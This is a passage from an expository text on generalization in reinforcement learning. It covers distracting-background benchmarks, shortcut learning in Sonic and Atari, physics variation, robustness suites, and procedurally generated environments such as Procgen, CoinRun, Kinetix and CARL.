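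In each cell below, the first number is for RAD, which is SAC with random crops, and the second is for SODA, Hansen and Wang's own method.

| Task | Mild colours | Strong colours | Video, floor kept | Video everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 636 / 811 | 400 / 692 | 606 / 768 | 56 / 381 |
| Stand | 807 / 960 | 644 / 893 | 745 / 955 | 231 / 771 |
| Swing up a pole | 763 / 859 | 590 / 805 | 373 / 758 | 110 / 429 |

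SODA trains the policy only on ordinary images. In a separate training step, it blends each image half and half with an unrelated photograph and trains the network's image encoder to represent the blend the same way as the original. This teaches the encoder to ignore the photograph. The method improved the scores without changing how the agent learns to move.

RAD's walking score was more than ten times higher when the floor stayed visible than when the video covered it. Hansen and Wang found that their comparison methods tended to rely on features such as shadows, which can correlate with reward during training but may be missing during testing.

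Researchers still use these backgrounds, but not always to test agents on unseen images. *StarWM* (2026) trains agents with the benchmark's 100 "video_hard" clips in the background. It compares smoothly moving video with a version that keeps the visual clutter but removes the predictable motion, because a method that picks out whatever persists from one frame to the next may pick out the video by mistake.

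### Observational overfitting

An agent can use features in training that the task doesn't depend on, such as shadows. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*. Their main example is the *Sonic the Hedgehog* benchmark, in which the agent trains on 47 levels and earns reward for moving to the right.

The researchers mapped which parts of the screen most affected the agent's choices. The maps highlighted the timer and score display in the top-left corner, as well as clouds and other scenery. All of these change as Sonic advances, so in a familiar level they show how far he has got. An agent that saw only the score display still reached the training target, a return of 5,000.

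They then trained agents with a black rectangle over the display. The average return on new levels rose by about 10%, from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, where the standard deviation between runs was 40. Test returns remained far below those in training. The scenery was still visible, and the new levels also differed in layout.

To isolate the effect, Song and colleagues built tasks in which the physics never changes and the observation has two parts:

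$$\phi_\theta(s) = h(f(s), g_\theta(s))$$

Here $\theta$ identifies the level, $f$ displays the state the same way in every level, $g_\theta$ displays it differently in each level, and $h$ combines their outputs. In *Sonic*, $f$ would draw the character and the monsters, and $g_\theta$ would draw the scenery.

A linear version shows why reward alone can't correct the mistake. Suppose the best action is $Ps$ for some matrix $P$, and the agent sees $W_c s$ and $W_\theta s$, where $W_c$ is the same in all levels and $W_\theta$ is random for each level. Both matrices preserve all the information in $s$, so that $W_c^\top W_c = W_\theta^\top W_\theta = I$. For an agent trained on a single level, any mixture of the two parts then gives the right action:

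$$\alpha P W_c^\top (W_c s) + (1-\alpha) P W_\theta^\top (W_\theta s) = Ps$$

Every value of $\alpha$ gives the same training reward. In a new level $\theta'$, the second term becomes $(1-\alpha) P W_\theta^\top W_{\theta'} s$, which is generally wrong, so only $\alpha = 1$ is sure to work there. The researchers proved that, in a one-step version of the problem, ordinary gradient descent from a random start does not remove the unwanted term.

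Larger networks did not always make this worse. Adding layers to the linear policy narrowed the generalization gap, even though stacked linear layers can represent only what a single layer can. In another test, three image-processing networks saw only the level-specific part, so they had to memorize. The smallest memorized 30 levels, while the largest could not memorize two. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues had found that larger networks memorized more mazes, so size alone does not determine how much a network will memorize.

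### Changing mass, length and friction

Packer and colleagues gave their agents numerical states instead of images. In each of six tasks, they varied two or three physical properties but kept the goal the same. The properties included the length and mass of a pendulum, the force that pushes a cart, and the power, density and joint friction of simulated robots. Each property had a default value, an ordinary range, and an extreme range on either side of the ordinary one.

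They measured the percentage of episodes in which the agent met a fixed goal, such as walking 20 metres. Raw returns would have been misleading because a heavier robot uses more energy, which changes its reward for the same walk.

The study compared PPO and A2C with two methods designed to handle changing physics. EPOpt trains mainly on the worst 10% of episodes, to make the policy robust to hard conditions. RL² gives the agent a memory of its recent actions and rewards, so that it can work out the current physics. The table compares PPO's success rates with those of the other methods, in per cent.

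| Method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| RL² with A2C | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| RL² with PPO | 22 | 30 | 21 |

Packer and colleagues concluded that the ordinary algorithms generalized better overall than the specialized ones. EPOpt improved PPO only on the three tasks with continuous actions. RL² often failed to learn even the default task, so its low scores are weak evidence about whether an agent with memory could adapt to new physics.

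Success rates also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. A2C balanced the pole in every interpolation episode and about 94% of extrapolation episodes. PPO made a one-legged robot hop the full distance in 86% of default episodes, 40% of interpolation episodes and 10% of extrapolation episodes.

Some of these drops may have nothing to do with generalization, because the new physics can make a task harder for any agent. A very long, light pole, for example, is harder to balance. Testing agents trained on the extreme range would show how much of the drop comes from difficulty alone. Packer and colleagues trained such agents but left their results out of these three summary figures.

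### Simplified Atari games

A test that makes the game easier largely avoids this problem. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 variations on 16 Atari games, some simpler and some harder than the originals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) expanded the collection to more than 224 variations on over 33 games. Each variation overwrites values in the console's memory while the game runs. Some only recolour objects, while others change how the game works. In one version of *Freeway*, for instance, all the cars stand still, so the chicken can easily cross the road.

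The clearest example is *Pong*. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work had found that agents learn to use the opponent's paddle in this way. In the "lazy enemy" variation, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. This should make no difference to a player who watches the ball, but the agents' performance drops.

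Delfosse and colleagues tested agents trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions. They corrected each score for what a random agent earns on the same version of the game. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 simplified games. They also had about 130 people practise an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then play it for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They got slightly worse at *Bank Heist* and clearly worse at *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the maze was new.

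The result is good evidence that these agents rely on shortcuts, but two features of the study exaggerate the contrast with people. The researchers chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them. People could also learn during their 15 minutes with the new version, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. Selection is less of a problem in a broader comparison on 17 games with up to four variations each, where every type of agent still performed worse on the variations. IMPALA's average remained above the human expert level in that comparison.

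### Current robustness suites

Recent suites let researchers apply many kinds of disturbance to the same agent. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) can disturb the observed state, the reward, the action and the physics. The disturbances are random or, in the hardest mode, chosen by an adversary to do the most damage. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) added delays and changes of scene in *RobustRLlib* and tested trained agents under 273 disturbances.

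In their main comparison, robust methods, designed to withstand such changes, beat standard ones at every level of severity. The robust methods' lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances to 5.1 under the most severe, and both groups' scores fell. This doesn't necessarily contradict Packer and colleagues' conclusion, because the two studies classify methods differently. One of the strongest robust methods in the 2026 study trains an ordinary algorithm on randomly varied physics. Packer and colleagues counted that as ordinary training on a range of values, and it did well in their study too.

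A method's intended purpose did not reliably predict its strengths. One designed to resist false observations also did best when the disturbance affected the agent's actions. When Chen and colleagues combined several disturbances on a hopping robot and a pushing arm, two of the strongest methods scored less than half as much as normal. Changes in physics lowered scores the most in both tasks. Delay was the second most harmful disturbance for the hopper, which lost about two thirds of its score because a balancing robot falls over when it reacts late.

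Changing the images hurt performance more than changing the physics for a robot policy that works from camera pictures and written instructions. Chen and colleagues trained it to insert a battery into a computer mouse. It kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity they tried, but only 33% under the strongest blur. The amount of change in the picture did not predict the drop in performance. Brightening altered the frames about seven times as much as blurring but had almost no effect on performance.

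### Do distracting backgrounds test a skill?

Adding an irrelevant background may test only visual filtering. An agent may have learned to walk but fail to pick out its own legs against a video of traffic. SODA's results fit this interpretation, since training the network to ignore photographs raised the scores without teaching the agent anything new about walking. Zhang, Wu and Pineau themselves complained that popular benchmarks mix up the difficulty of seeing with that of choosing good actions.

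An agent that ignores irrelevant visual details may still play badly when the game itself changes. Delfosse and colleagues tested agents that first convert the screen into a list of objects and their positions. Colour changes had very little effect on these agents, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in performance.

Unrelated videos may be too easy even as tests of filtering, because many methods assume that a distraction has no connection with the agent's actions or rewards, and a random video never violates that assumption. To make the test harder, *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022) adds recordings of a similar robot behind the real one in one of every three videos. *Policy-shaped prediction* (2024) uses a background that depends entirely on the agent's previous action. Agents that learn by predicting future images did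 badly there compared with the Distracting Control Suite, and they learned to reproduce the background in excellent detail.

An agent that fails when the images change may never have learned the intended skill. In *Sonic*, an agent could earn the full training return using only the score display, without learning to respond to obstacles. When an irrelevant feature is correlated with progress, testing whether the agent ignores it also tests what the agent has learned. For a robot that works from a camera, finding the relevant objects is also part of the task.

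The objection therefore holds for backgrounds unrelated to the task, but is much weaker for features that predict reward. Image tests can also miss shortcuts. In *Pong*, the opponent's paddle follows the ball whatever video plays behind the game, so an agent that watches the paddle instead of the ball could pass every background test. Its mistake appears only when the opponent behaves differently.

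## Generating new levels

Changing the background or the friction value leaves most of a level unchanged, but a level generator can change nearly everything at once, including the walls, enemies and scenery. It can also produce an unlimited number of levels.

### How a generator builds a level

The maze with the cheese can serve as an example, with a key and a locked door added. This makes it similar to Heist, a Procgen game in which the player collects keys to reach a gem. A generator could build one such level as follows:

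1. *Seed.* The researcher supplies a number, such as 17. The program turns it into a long, fixed sequence of random-looking numbers, and every later step uses the next numbers in that sequence.
2. *Random draws.* The program uses the first numbers to choose the level's general properties. Here it draws a width of five cells from a range of 3 to 25.
3. *Layout.* The program starts with a wall between every pair of neighbouring cells, which makes 40 walls. It goes through them in random order and removes a wall only if the cells on either side are not yet connected. After 24 removals, exactly one route links any two cells. This method is Kruskal's algorithm, which Procgen uses for its mazes.
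4. *Objects.* The program puts the agent, the cheese, the key and the door in random positions.
5. *Textures.* It picks pictures for the walls, the floor and the background.
6. *Solvability check.* The agent must be able to reach the key without passing through the door. If it can't, the program draws new positions.
7. *Finished level.* The game begins, and the agent receives a picture of the level but not the seed.

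*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) describes how each Procgen game builds its levels. Many of the generators avoid unsolvable levels during construction instead of checking for them at the end. In Climber, the program adds one reachable platform after another and leaves out any enemy that would block the way. In Jumper, it makes cave-like levels by repeatedly updating each cell according to its neighbours, then roughens long vertical walls to give the player small ledges to climb. The researchers believe that over 99% of levels in each game are solvable, but they don't guarantee it.

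Ensuring that levels can be solved is much harder when each level is a different machine. In Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics simulator, the generator adds circles, polygons, joints, motors and thrusters one at a time. The agent controls the motors and thrusters, and has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) discard levels that are solved when the agent does nothing, but consider it largely infeasible to identify the unsolvable ones.

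They deal with unsolvable levels during training instead. Their method regularly tests the current agent on many random levels, estimates its success rate $p$ on each, and then trains it on the levels with the highest $p(1-p)$. This value is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always or never succeeds, so the method skips unsolvable levels. It also skips solvable levels that are still too hard for the agent, until the agent improves.

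### Splitting the seeds

A researcher can separate training levels from test levels by giving each set its own range of seeds. According to the Procgen documentation, PyPI's *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, two settings control the range, the lowest seed and the number of levels, where zero levels means no limit.

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses a typical split. The training levels are seeds 0 to 199, and the test levels start at seed 200 with no upper limit. Each training episode uses one of the 200 training levels, so the agent plays the same levels repeatedly and never sees the test levels during training.

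Procgen tests agents on the full range of seeds, including those used in training. The overlap makes almost no difference because the training levels are a tiny fraction of the total. CoinRun, the game that led to Procgen, has $2^{32}$ seeds, or about 4.3 billion, so a training set of 500 levels contains about one seed in 8.6 million. This split makes nearly all the test seeds new, but it doesn't determine how the test levels differ from the training levels.

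### Sonic had too few levels

The *Sonic the Hedgehog* benchmark, a forerunner, used levels designed by people. Nichol and colleagues took 58 levels from three games and held out 11. The games group levels into zones with shared scenery and objects. The researchers picked zones at random and held out one level from each, so the test levels had mostly familiar objects in new layouts.

An agent earned 9,000 points for reaching the end of a level, with partial credit for partial progress, and up to 1,000 more for speed. PPO averaged 1,489 points when it learned each test level from scratch, and 3,128 when it first trained on the 47 training levels. Four people averaged 7,438. They practised on the training levels for two hours, then played each test level for one hour. The agents had a million steps per test level, or over 18 hours of game time.

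A simple scripted method that ignored the screen scored 1,904, more than PPO trained from scratch. It tried sequences of moves and increasingly repeated the ones with the highest average reward, much as the Brute did on Atari. The benchmark used a form of sticky actions, but the method still made progress, probably because an agent earns reward for nearly every step to the right.

When PPO trained on 47 levels, it stopped improving on the test levels after about 50 million steps, though it kept improving on the training levels. If it had not practiced on the test levels, its scores there hardly rose after the first few million steps. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues later wrote that agents had struggled to generalize from so few levels and that progress had been hard to measure.

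### CoinRun

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed CoinRun to supply as many levels as an experiment needed. It is a platform game like *Sonic*, but much simpler. The agent starts at the far left and has 1,000 steps to reach a coin at the far right. Saws, moving enemies and pits lie in between, and touching one ends the episode. The coin is the only source of reward. Because it is always at the far right, other researchers were later able to train agents that ignored it.

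The generator first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3. The difficulty affects how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. Every training set therefore contains both easy and hard levels.

The researchers trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, during which an agent with unlimited levels encountered about two million of them. The researchers repeated the experiment five times with new training sets. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, in training and then on new levels, for two image-processing networks, one with three convolutional layers and the other the 15-layer network from the IMPALA agent.

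| Training levels | 3-layer network | 15-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 99.4 / 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 / 70.5 | 99.2 / 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 97.7 / 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 |

The number of levels an agent needs depends on its network. After training on 4,000 levels, the generalization gap was nearly 12 points for the small network and less than 2 for the deeper one. With only 100 training levels, the deeper network had no advantage, and both solved about two thirds of new levels. An even larger version, with five residual blocks instead of three and twice as many channels per layer, did better than the deeper one when trained on 500 levels. Increasing the size further brought diminishing returns.

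Supervised learning has standard methods for reducing overfitting, known as regularization. Reinforcement-learning researchers had seldom used them, presumably because regularization shows no benefit when an agent is tested on its training levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues tried four methods with the 15-layer network and 500 levels:

- *A weight penalty* (L2 regularization) discourages large weights in the network. It clearly narrowed the gap and worked best at a strength of $10^{-4}$.
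- *Dropout* switches off random parts of the network during training. It helped less than the weight penalty and worked best when it switched off 10%.
- *Data augmentation* changes the training images. Here it covered random rectangles with random colours, which raised test scores.
- *Batch normalization* rescales the signals inside the network using the average and spread of the current batch of data. It also raised test scores considerably.

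Combining the weight penalty, augmentation and batch normalization worked only slightly better than the best of them alone. The researchers suggest that all three may address similar causes of overfitting.

Randomness during training helped more than any of these methods. The researchers replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones, and separately increased the entropy bonus, a reward in PPO for keeping the choice of actions varied. Each change improved test scores by about the same amount. These agents trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as those with the weight penalty, so the comparison is not exact. The researchers had little success combining randomness with regularization, and could not explain why.

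In CoinRun, the best moment to jump depends on the character's speed, which a single image doesn't show. The researchers therefore painted two small squares in the upper left corner of each image, with shades that showed the horizontal and vertical speed. This let a policy without memory choose good actions from the current image alone.

Agents could also work out their speed from several recent frames or with a recurrent network. Agents that did so learned adequately, but more slowly, and generalized less well. The later Procgen version of CoinRun removed the squares, which made the game much harder, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

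### Procgen

One game may not represent the problems that agents face in general, so Procgen has 16, including CoinRun. The player dodges enemy fire in Starpilot, digs for diamonds under falling boulders in Miner, and eats smaller fish while avoiding larger ones in BigFish. In every game, the agent sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses from the same 15 actions, so researchers can run one training program on all 16 games.

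Unlike noisy Atari games, Procgen games are deterministic within a level. An agent could memorize a sequence of moves for one level, but the sequence would be useless on the next. The designers also made the games require little memory, so that agents without it would perform about as well as agents with it.

Each game has a hard and an easy setting. The designers recommend training on 500 levels for 200 million steps in the hard setting, and on 200 levels for 25 million steps in the easy one, which needs about an eighth of the computing time. In both settings, agents are then tested zero-shot on the full range of levels.

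Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained PPO on sets of 100 to 100,000 hard levels to find out how many levels agents need to generalize. Agents overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalization gap. In OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), the announcement of the suite, the same researchers wrote that agents need 500 to 1,000 levels before they generalize at all. They chose a standard set of 500 levels because better methods should make a visible difference near this point.

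In some games, the gap between training and test scores was small after training on 500 levels only because the agent also did badly in training. Network size mattered here too. The small network that researchers often used for Atari almost completely failed to learn, while widening the IMPALA network improved both learning speed and test scores.

### Why more levels can raise training scores

In many Procgen games, training scores rose once the training set passed a certain size. In supervised learning, they usually fall as the training set grows, because there is more to fit. The rise is clear in CoinRun-Platforms, a harder version of CoinRun with several coins scattered over larger levels. The scores below are from experiments by Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, who trained every agent for two billion steps.

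| Training levels | Training score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

The training score fell as the number of training levels grew to 1,600 and memorization became harder. It then rose, and with 409,600 levels it was higher than with 100. The researchers attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. An agent can learn to jump over a gap or avoid a monster on the many easy levels in a large set, then use those skills on harder levels. This works only if the agent generalizes from one training level to another.

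A varied training set gives the agent some levels that it can solve by chance and learn from. An experiment with single levels supports this. In each of eight Procgen games, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues picked one hard level on which a random agent would almost never find any reward. After 200 million steps of training on that level alone, PPO still had an average return of zero.

The higher training scores in the table for CoinRun-Platforms show that agents can learn faster with more variety. They do not prove that more levels raise the best score an agent can eventually reach, because training was not finished after two billion steps. With unlimited levels, agents levelled off at about 20 points after roughly six billion steps.

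### Training on a fixed sequence of levels

Many video games present their levels in a fixed order. To imitate this, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained agents on a single fixed sequence of Procgen levels, using the easy setting. Each episode began on the first level. An agent that completed a level moved on to the next, and one that failed started over. The sequence had no end, but agents rarely got past the 20th level in any game.

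In most games, agents learned to complete the first several levels, and their training scores rose steadily. A researcher who saw only these scores would have concluded that the agents were learning to play.

The researchers then tested the agents on sequences of randomly chosen levels with the same rules and difficulty. Scores were far lower. The apparent progress had come from getting better at particular levels rather than at the game, and the researchers concluded that the agents had "learned almost nothing about the underlying level distribution".

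However, the experiment changes two things at once. The levels come in a fixed order, and the agent sees very few of them because it rarely gets past the 20th. It practises the first levels most, since every episode starts there. The results for small training sets suggest that 20 levels would produce a large gap in any order. The experiment is therefore better evidence about training on few levels than about the effect of order, but an agent that trains on one ordinary game has both problems.

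### What other generated environments demand

Procgen mostly tests whether an agent can recognize what is on the screen and react correctly. Other generated environments also require skills such as planning, memory and long exploration.

Obstacle Tower (2019) is a generated three-dimensional world seen from behind the character. The agent has to control its movements and plan its way through the tower. Obstacle Tower tests several abilities in one complex game, while Procgen spreads its tests over 16 simpler ones.

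MiniGrid is a set of small grid worlds and is popular because it runs quickly. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) considered both MiniGrid and Procgen too simple to be a serious challenge for research on open-ended learning.

NetHack, a text-based dungeon game, is at the other extreme. The player must descend through about fifty generated floors, find an amulet and carry it out, which usually takes people years of practice. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which turned the game into a benchmark, emphasizes exploration, managing limited resources and the constant discovery of new objects and rules. The game also runs much more slowly than simulators built for graphics processors.

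Craftax has some of NetHack's complexity but runs much faster. The player gathers materials, makes tools and fights 19 kinds of creature on nine generated floors. The effect of each colour of potion changes from one episode to the next, so an agent has to drink a potion to find out what it does, then remember the result. A policy without memory can't do this, however many worlds it has trained on.

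Agents could train on Craftax for a billion steps in about an hour on one graphics card. In the 2024 experiments, PPO with memory did best. It mastered most of the basic tasks and some intermediate ones, but made no progress on the hardest. Extra rewards for exploring new situations did not raise the score.

Kinetix tests whether an agent can control machines it has never seen. Matthews and colleagues trained agents on randomly generated levels and tested them on 74 levels designed by people, including a walking robot, a pinball table and a car that has to jump a gap. The generator could in principle produce any of the test levels, but is very unlikely to. The agent sees the position, speed and other properties of every object, so the researchers point out that one policy could in theory be optimal on every level. This means a low score can't be blamed on missing information.

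After five billion steps, an agent trained on small levels solved most of the small test levels without practice. It was less successful on medium levels, and its progress on large ones was slow and uneven. The researchers suspect that more of the large random levels are unsolvable, which leaves less useful training data.

Training on random levels helped more than training on the test level itself on only two of the 74 levels. On one of them, the car must first back away from the goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. PPO trained only on this level never reached the goal in a billion steps. The agent trained on random levels succeeded about 5% of the time at first, and reliably after a little further training.

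### Procgen scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers usually report Procgen results on a normalized scale, where 1 is close to the best possible score. Recent papers often use the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all runs so that a few unusual ones don't dominate. Most use the easy setting with 200 training levels. For the hard setting, Procgen's designers recommend 500 levels, but some later studies use 1,000.

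Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, raised the test score of the VSOP algorithm from 0.43 to 0.70 without changing how it learns. They gave it the last 16 frames instead of one, used filters that cover time as well as space, and doubled the number of filters. Several frames can reveal motion, including the speed that the original CoinRun painted into the image. Jesson and Jiang lacked the computing power to measure the effects of the extra frames and extra filters separately.

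The changes to frames and filters did not help PPO in the same way, and they lowered its scores in some games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues had also found that extra frames made little difference to PPO. Jesson and Jiang suspect that PPO, which explores less than VSOP, doesn't collect enough varied experience to benefit from a more powerful network.

A change to one layer helped PPO more. The IMPALA network turns an image into a set of feature maps, which record how strongly features such as edges appear at each position. It then joins all the values into one list and passes them to a layer with a separate weight for each. In the standard version, this layer contains 84% of the network's weights. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) replaced each map with its average. The average preserves how strongly a feature appears but loses most of the information about where it appears.

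Their largest network scored 17% higher on new levels than the largest IMPALA network, with 35% fewer weights. The gains were greatest in games where the view doesn't follow the agent. In those games, the agent and other objects can appear anywhere in the picture, so it helps to recognize them in any position, as the convolutional networks did in Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues' mazes.

Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) then studied image resolution in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*. Procgen's 64-by-64-pixel images can blur small objects so badly that it is hard to tell which way a fish is facing. The researchers built a version of Procgen that can draw the same scenes at other resolutions. At higher resolutions, the agent sees the same area in more detail, while the levels, rules and rewards stay the same.

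They trained PPO with both networks at five resolutions. With the widest Impoola network, the generalization gap fell from about 0.30 at 48 by 48 pixels to 0.23 at 112 by 112. The Procgen standard is 64 by 64, so a researcher moving up from it would gain less than this change suggests. Training scores changed only slightly, and most of the improvement was on new levels.

The best test score was 0.674, from Impoola at the highest resolution. IMPALA peaked at 0.527, at 80 by 80 pixels, and did worse at higher resolutions. IMPALA's single large layer grows with the number of pixels, while Impoola's stays the same size. IMPALA did benefit from higher resolution when it was given more layers, which shrink the feature maps before they reach the large layer.

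Higher resolution helped most in games with small or distant objects, such as Dodgeball and Starpilot, and made little difference in CoinRun. Some of the poor generalization measured in earlier studies was therefore probably due to low-resolution images. An agent can act correctly on a familiar level without seeing every object clearly, because it has learned what happens there, but on a new level it has to see the objects. Training at 112 by 112 pixels took about 2.7 times as long as at the standard resolution.

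Other researchers have improved test scores by changing what agents learn. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) introduced ExpGen, which also trains the agent to explore. In *Maze* and *Heist*, which are among the hardest Procgen games to generalize on, ExpGen scored 8.33 and 6.91 on test levels after training on 200 levels, compared with 5.78 and 2.54 for PPO. PPO had scored 9.45 and 7.97 on the training levels, so it failed mainly on new ones. ExpGen did not help in *BigFish*, where it scored 5.95 on the training levels, less than half of PPO's 14.24.

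Exploration also seems to help agents that learn by copying people. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) compares ordinary demonstrations with ones by people who could not see all the information about the task and had to search for the solution. Agents trained on the second kind kept improving on new levels, while those trained on ordinary demonstrations overfitted, and their test scores fell slightly as training continued.

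Regularization still helps. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) adds a penalty that favours simpler policies. With PPO and 500 hard levels, the penalty raised final scores in Dodgeball, FruitBot and StarPilot, and sped up learning in Jumper.

Procgen scores do not always measure the gap between an agent's performance on training levels and on new ones. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports a normalized average of 66% for Dreamer, an agent that learns to predict its environment and practises inside its own predictions, compared with 43% for PPO. Dreamer played better, but the paper gives one score per game after 50 million steps, so the results do not show how large the gap was for either agent.

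In the easy setting, the best of these test scores are about 0.7, from VSOP in 2024 and Impoola in 2026. Agents in the resolution study scored about 0.9 on their 200 training levels, so even the best of them lost roughly a quarter of their score on new levels.

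## What a random seed lets a test control

The best Procgen agents lose about a quarter of their score on new levels, and the benchmark makes it hard to find out why. The new levels might have longer mazes, more enemies or unfamiliar scenery, but researchers can't vary these features separately because they choose only the seed and the generator determines the rest.

Kirk and colleagues criticize benchmarks built only on seeds because a seed is an arbitrary label. Seed 18 doesn't make a level slightly larger or harder than seed 17, so a researcher can't ask for test levels that differ from the training levels in one chosen way. To measure the effect of enemies alone, the researcher would have to label the generated levels or take the generator's code apart.

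### Three ways to divide the seeds

The main choice left to the researcher is how many levels to train on. Kirk and colleagues describe three options:

- *One level.* The agent trains on one seed and is tested on the full range. Kirk and colleagues found no seed-only benchmark that did this, probably because it is so hard. Moulin, Francois-Lavet and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, later trained each of their MiniGrid agents on one maze and tested it on 1,000 others. They wanted agents of very different quality, including complete failures, and expected training on several mazes to push the scores towards the average. A score from this test may therefore depend heavily on which level the agent trained on.
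- *A small set.* Procgen uses this option. The agent can overfit to the training levels, so the test measures a generalization gap. Repeating it with larger sets shows how many levels the agent needs.
- *All levels but a few.* The agent trains on nearly the whole range, and the researcher holds back some seeds for testing. MiniGrid and the NetHack Learning Environment are commonly used this way. The test can catch memorization, but otherwise it mostly measures how well the agent learns. Kirk and colleagues still want it to replace testing on the training environment as the standard throughout reinforcement learning.

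### A grid of two factors

Some environments let the researcher set individual factors directly, as Packer and colleagues did with friction and mass. Suppose the maze generator has one setting for the share of cells that are walls and another for the number of enemies. In training, the agent meets one enemy in mazes with 10% to 30% walls, and up to three enemies in mazes with 10% walls, so it never meets extra enemies and extra walls together.

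The table gives invented success rates on new mazes, in per cent. Bold marks the settings that occurred in training.

| Enemies | 10% walls | 20% walls | 30% walls | 40% walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **96** | **95** | **94** | 90 |
| 2 | **95** | 93 | 91 | 87 |
| 3 | **94** | 91 | 89 | 84 |
| 4 | 41 | 38 | 36 | 31 |

The bold cells test interpolation, since the mazes are new but the settings are familiar. The four cells with two or three enemies and 20% or 30% walls are unseen combinations. The last row and the last column test extrapolation, and the bottom right cell extrapolates in both factors. (Kirk and colleagues define unseen combinations by the convex hull of the training settings, the smallest region without dents that contains them. Their own examples are looser and count any pairing of values that the agent has seen separately, as this table does.)

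This agent copes with denser walls and unseen combinations, but fails when there is a fourth enemy. A seed-only test that mixed all 16 settings equally would give only an average of 78%, compared with 95% for the training settings, so the researcher couldn't tell what caused the drop.

Some of the drop with four enemies may come from difficulty alone, as in Packer and colleagues' tasks. Training a second agent on mazes with four enemies would show how much.

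Some factors, such as the type of enemy, have no natural order. Kirk and colleagues expect extrapolation to be hardest for these, because an agent can't infer how a dragon will behave from ghosts and spiders. They see no reason to expect agents trained with standard methods to act correctly on values they have never seen. An agent would need prior knowledge, built-in assumptions about what can vary, or the ability to adapt as it plays.

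### Results with adjustable factors

*Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) introduced CARL, a library that adds adjustable factors to existing environments, including simple control tasks, simulated robots, *Super Mario* levels and an RNA design task. Of CARL's 145 factors, 99% affect the dynamics and 4% affect the reward.

In one experiment, an agent learned to swing up a pendulum with the default physics and was then tested with one factor at a time changed to between 0.1 and 2.2 times its default. Changing the range of starting angles or speeds made almost no difference, but changing gravity, the pendulum's length, its maximum speed or the simulator's time step often caused failure. The task was hard at maximum speeds below 0.7 times the default and abruptly became easier above that, while performance changed more gradually with length.

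They then tested unseen combinations in CartPole, varying the pole's length and the time between updates. One training set covered a full rectangle of values. The other two resembled the maze example, with one factor varying while the other stayed within a narrow band or at a single value. Agents did fairly well within their training ranges, and those trained on the full rectangle also handled much of the area outside it. But no agent was reliable on unseen combinations or on values beyond the training range, even when the researchers added context values to its observations.

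*Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL* (Budhraja, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026) repeats the criticism of seed-based benchmarks and uses CARL instead. Its agents estimate hidden physical values from recent states and actions. The researchers compare each agent with a policy that receives the true values, and report the largest shortfall in reward as a fraction of that policy's reward.

A large feed-forward network landing a simulated spacecraft had a worst shortfall of 0.18 when vertical gravity varied and 1.47 when sideways gravity varied. The corresponding figures for a recurrent network were 0.37 and 0.24. The feed-forward network's weakness was specific to sideways gravity, which a single score over both factors would have hidden.

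The shortfall when one factor varied did not reliably predict the shortfall when two varied together. For the recurrent network on the pendulum, the shortfall was 0.72 with varying gravity, 0.84 with varying length and 1.24 with both. In Mountain Car, it was 0.15 with varying gravity, 0.22 with varying engine force and 0.17 with both.

*KAGE-Bench* (2026) applies the same idea to images. In each of its 34 pairs of training and test settings, the two settings differ in exactly one visual parameter and share the same control problem. Some changes caused no loss, while others made performance collapse despite strong training scores. The pairs were chosen to include both mild and severe generalization gaps, so the results don't show how common severe gaps are.

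### Opening Procgen's generator

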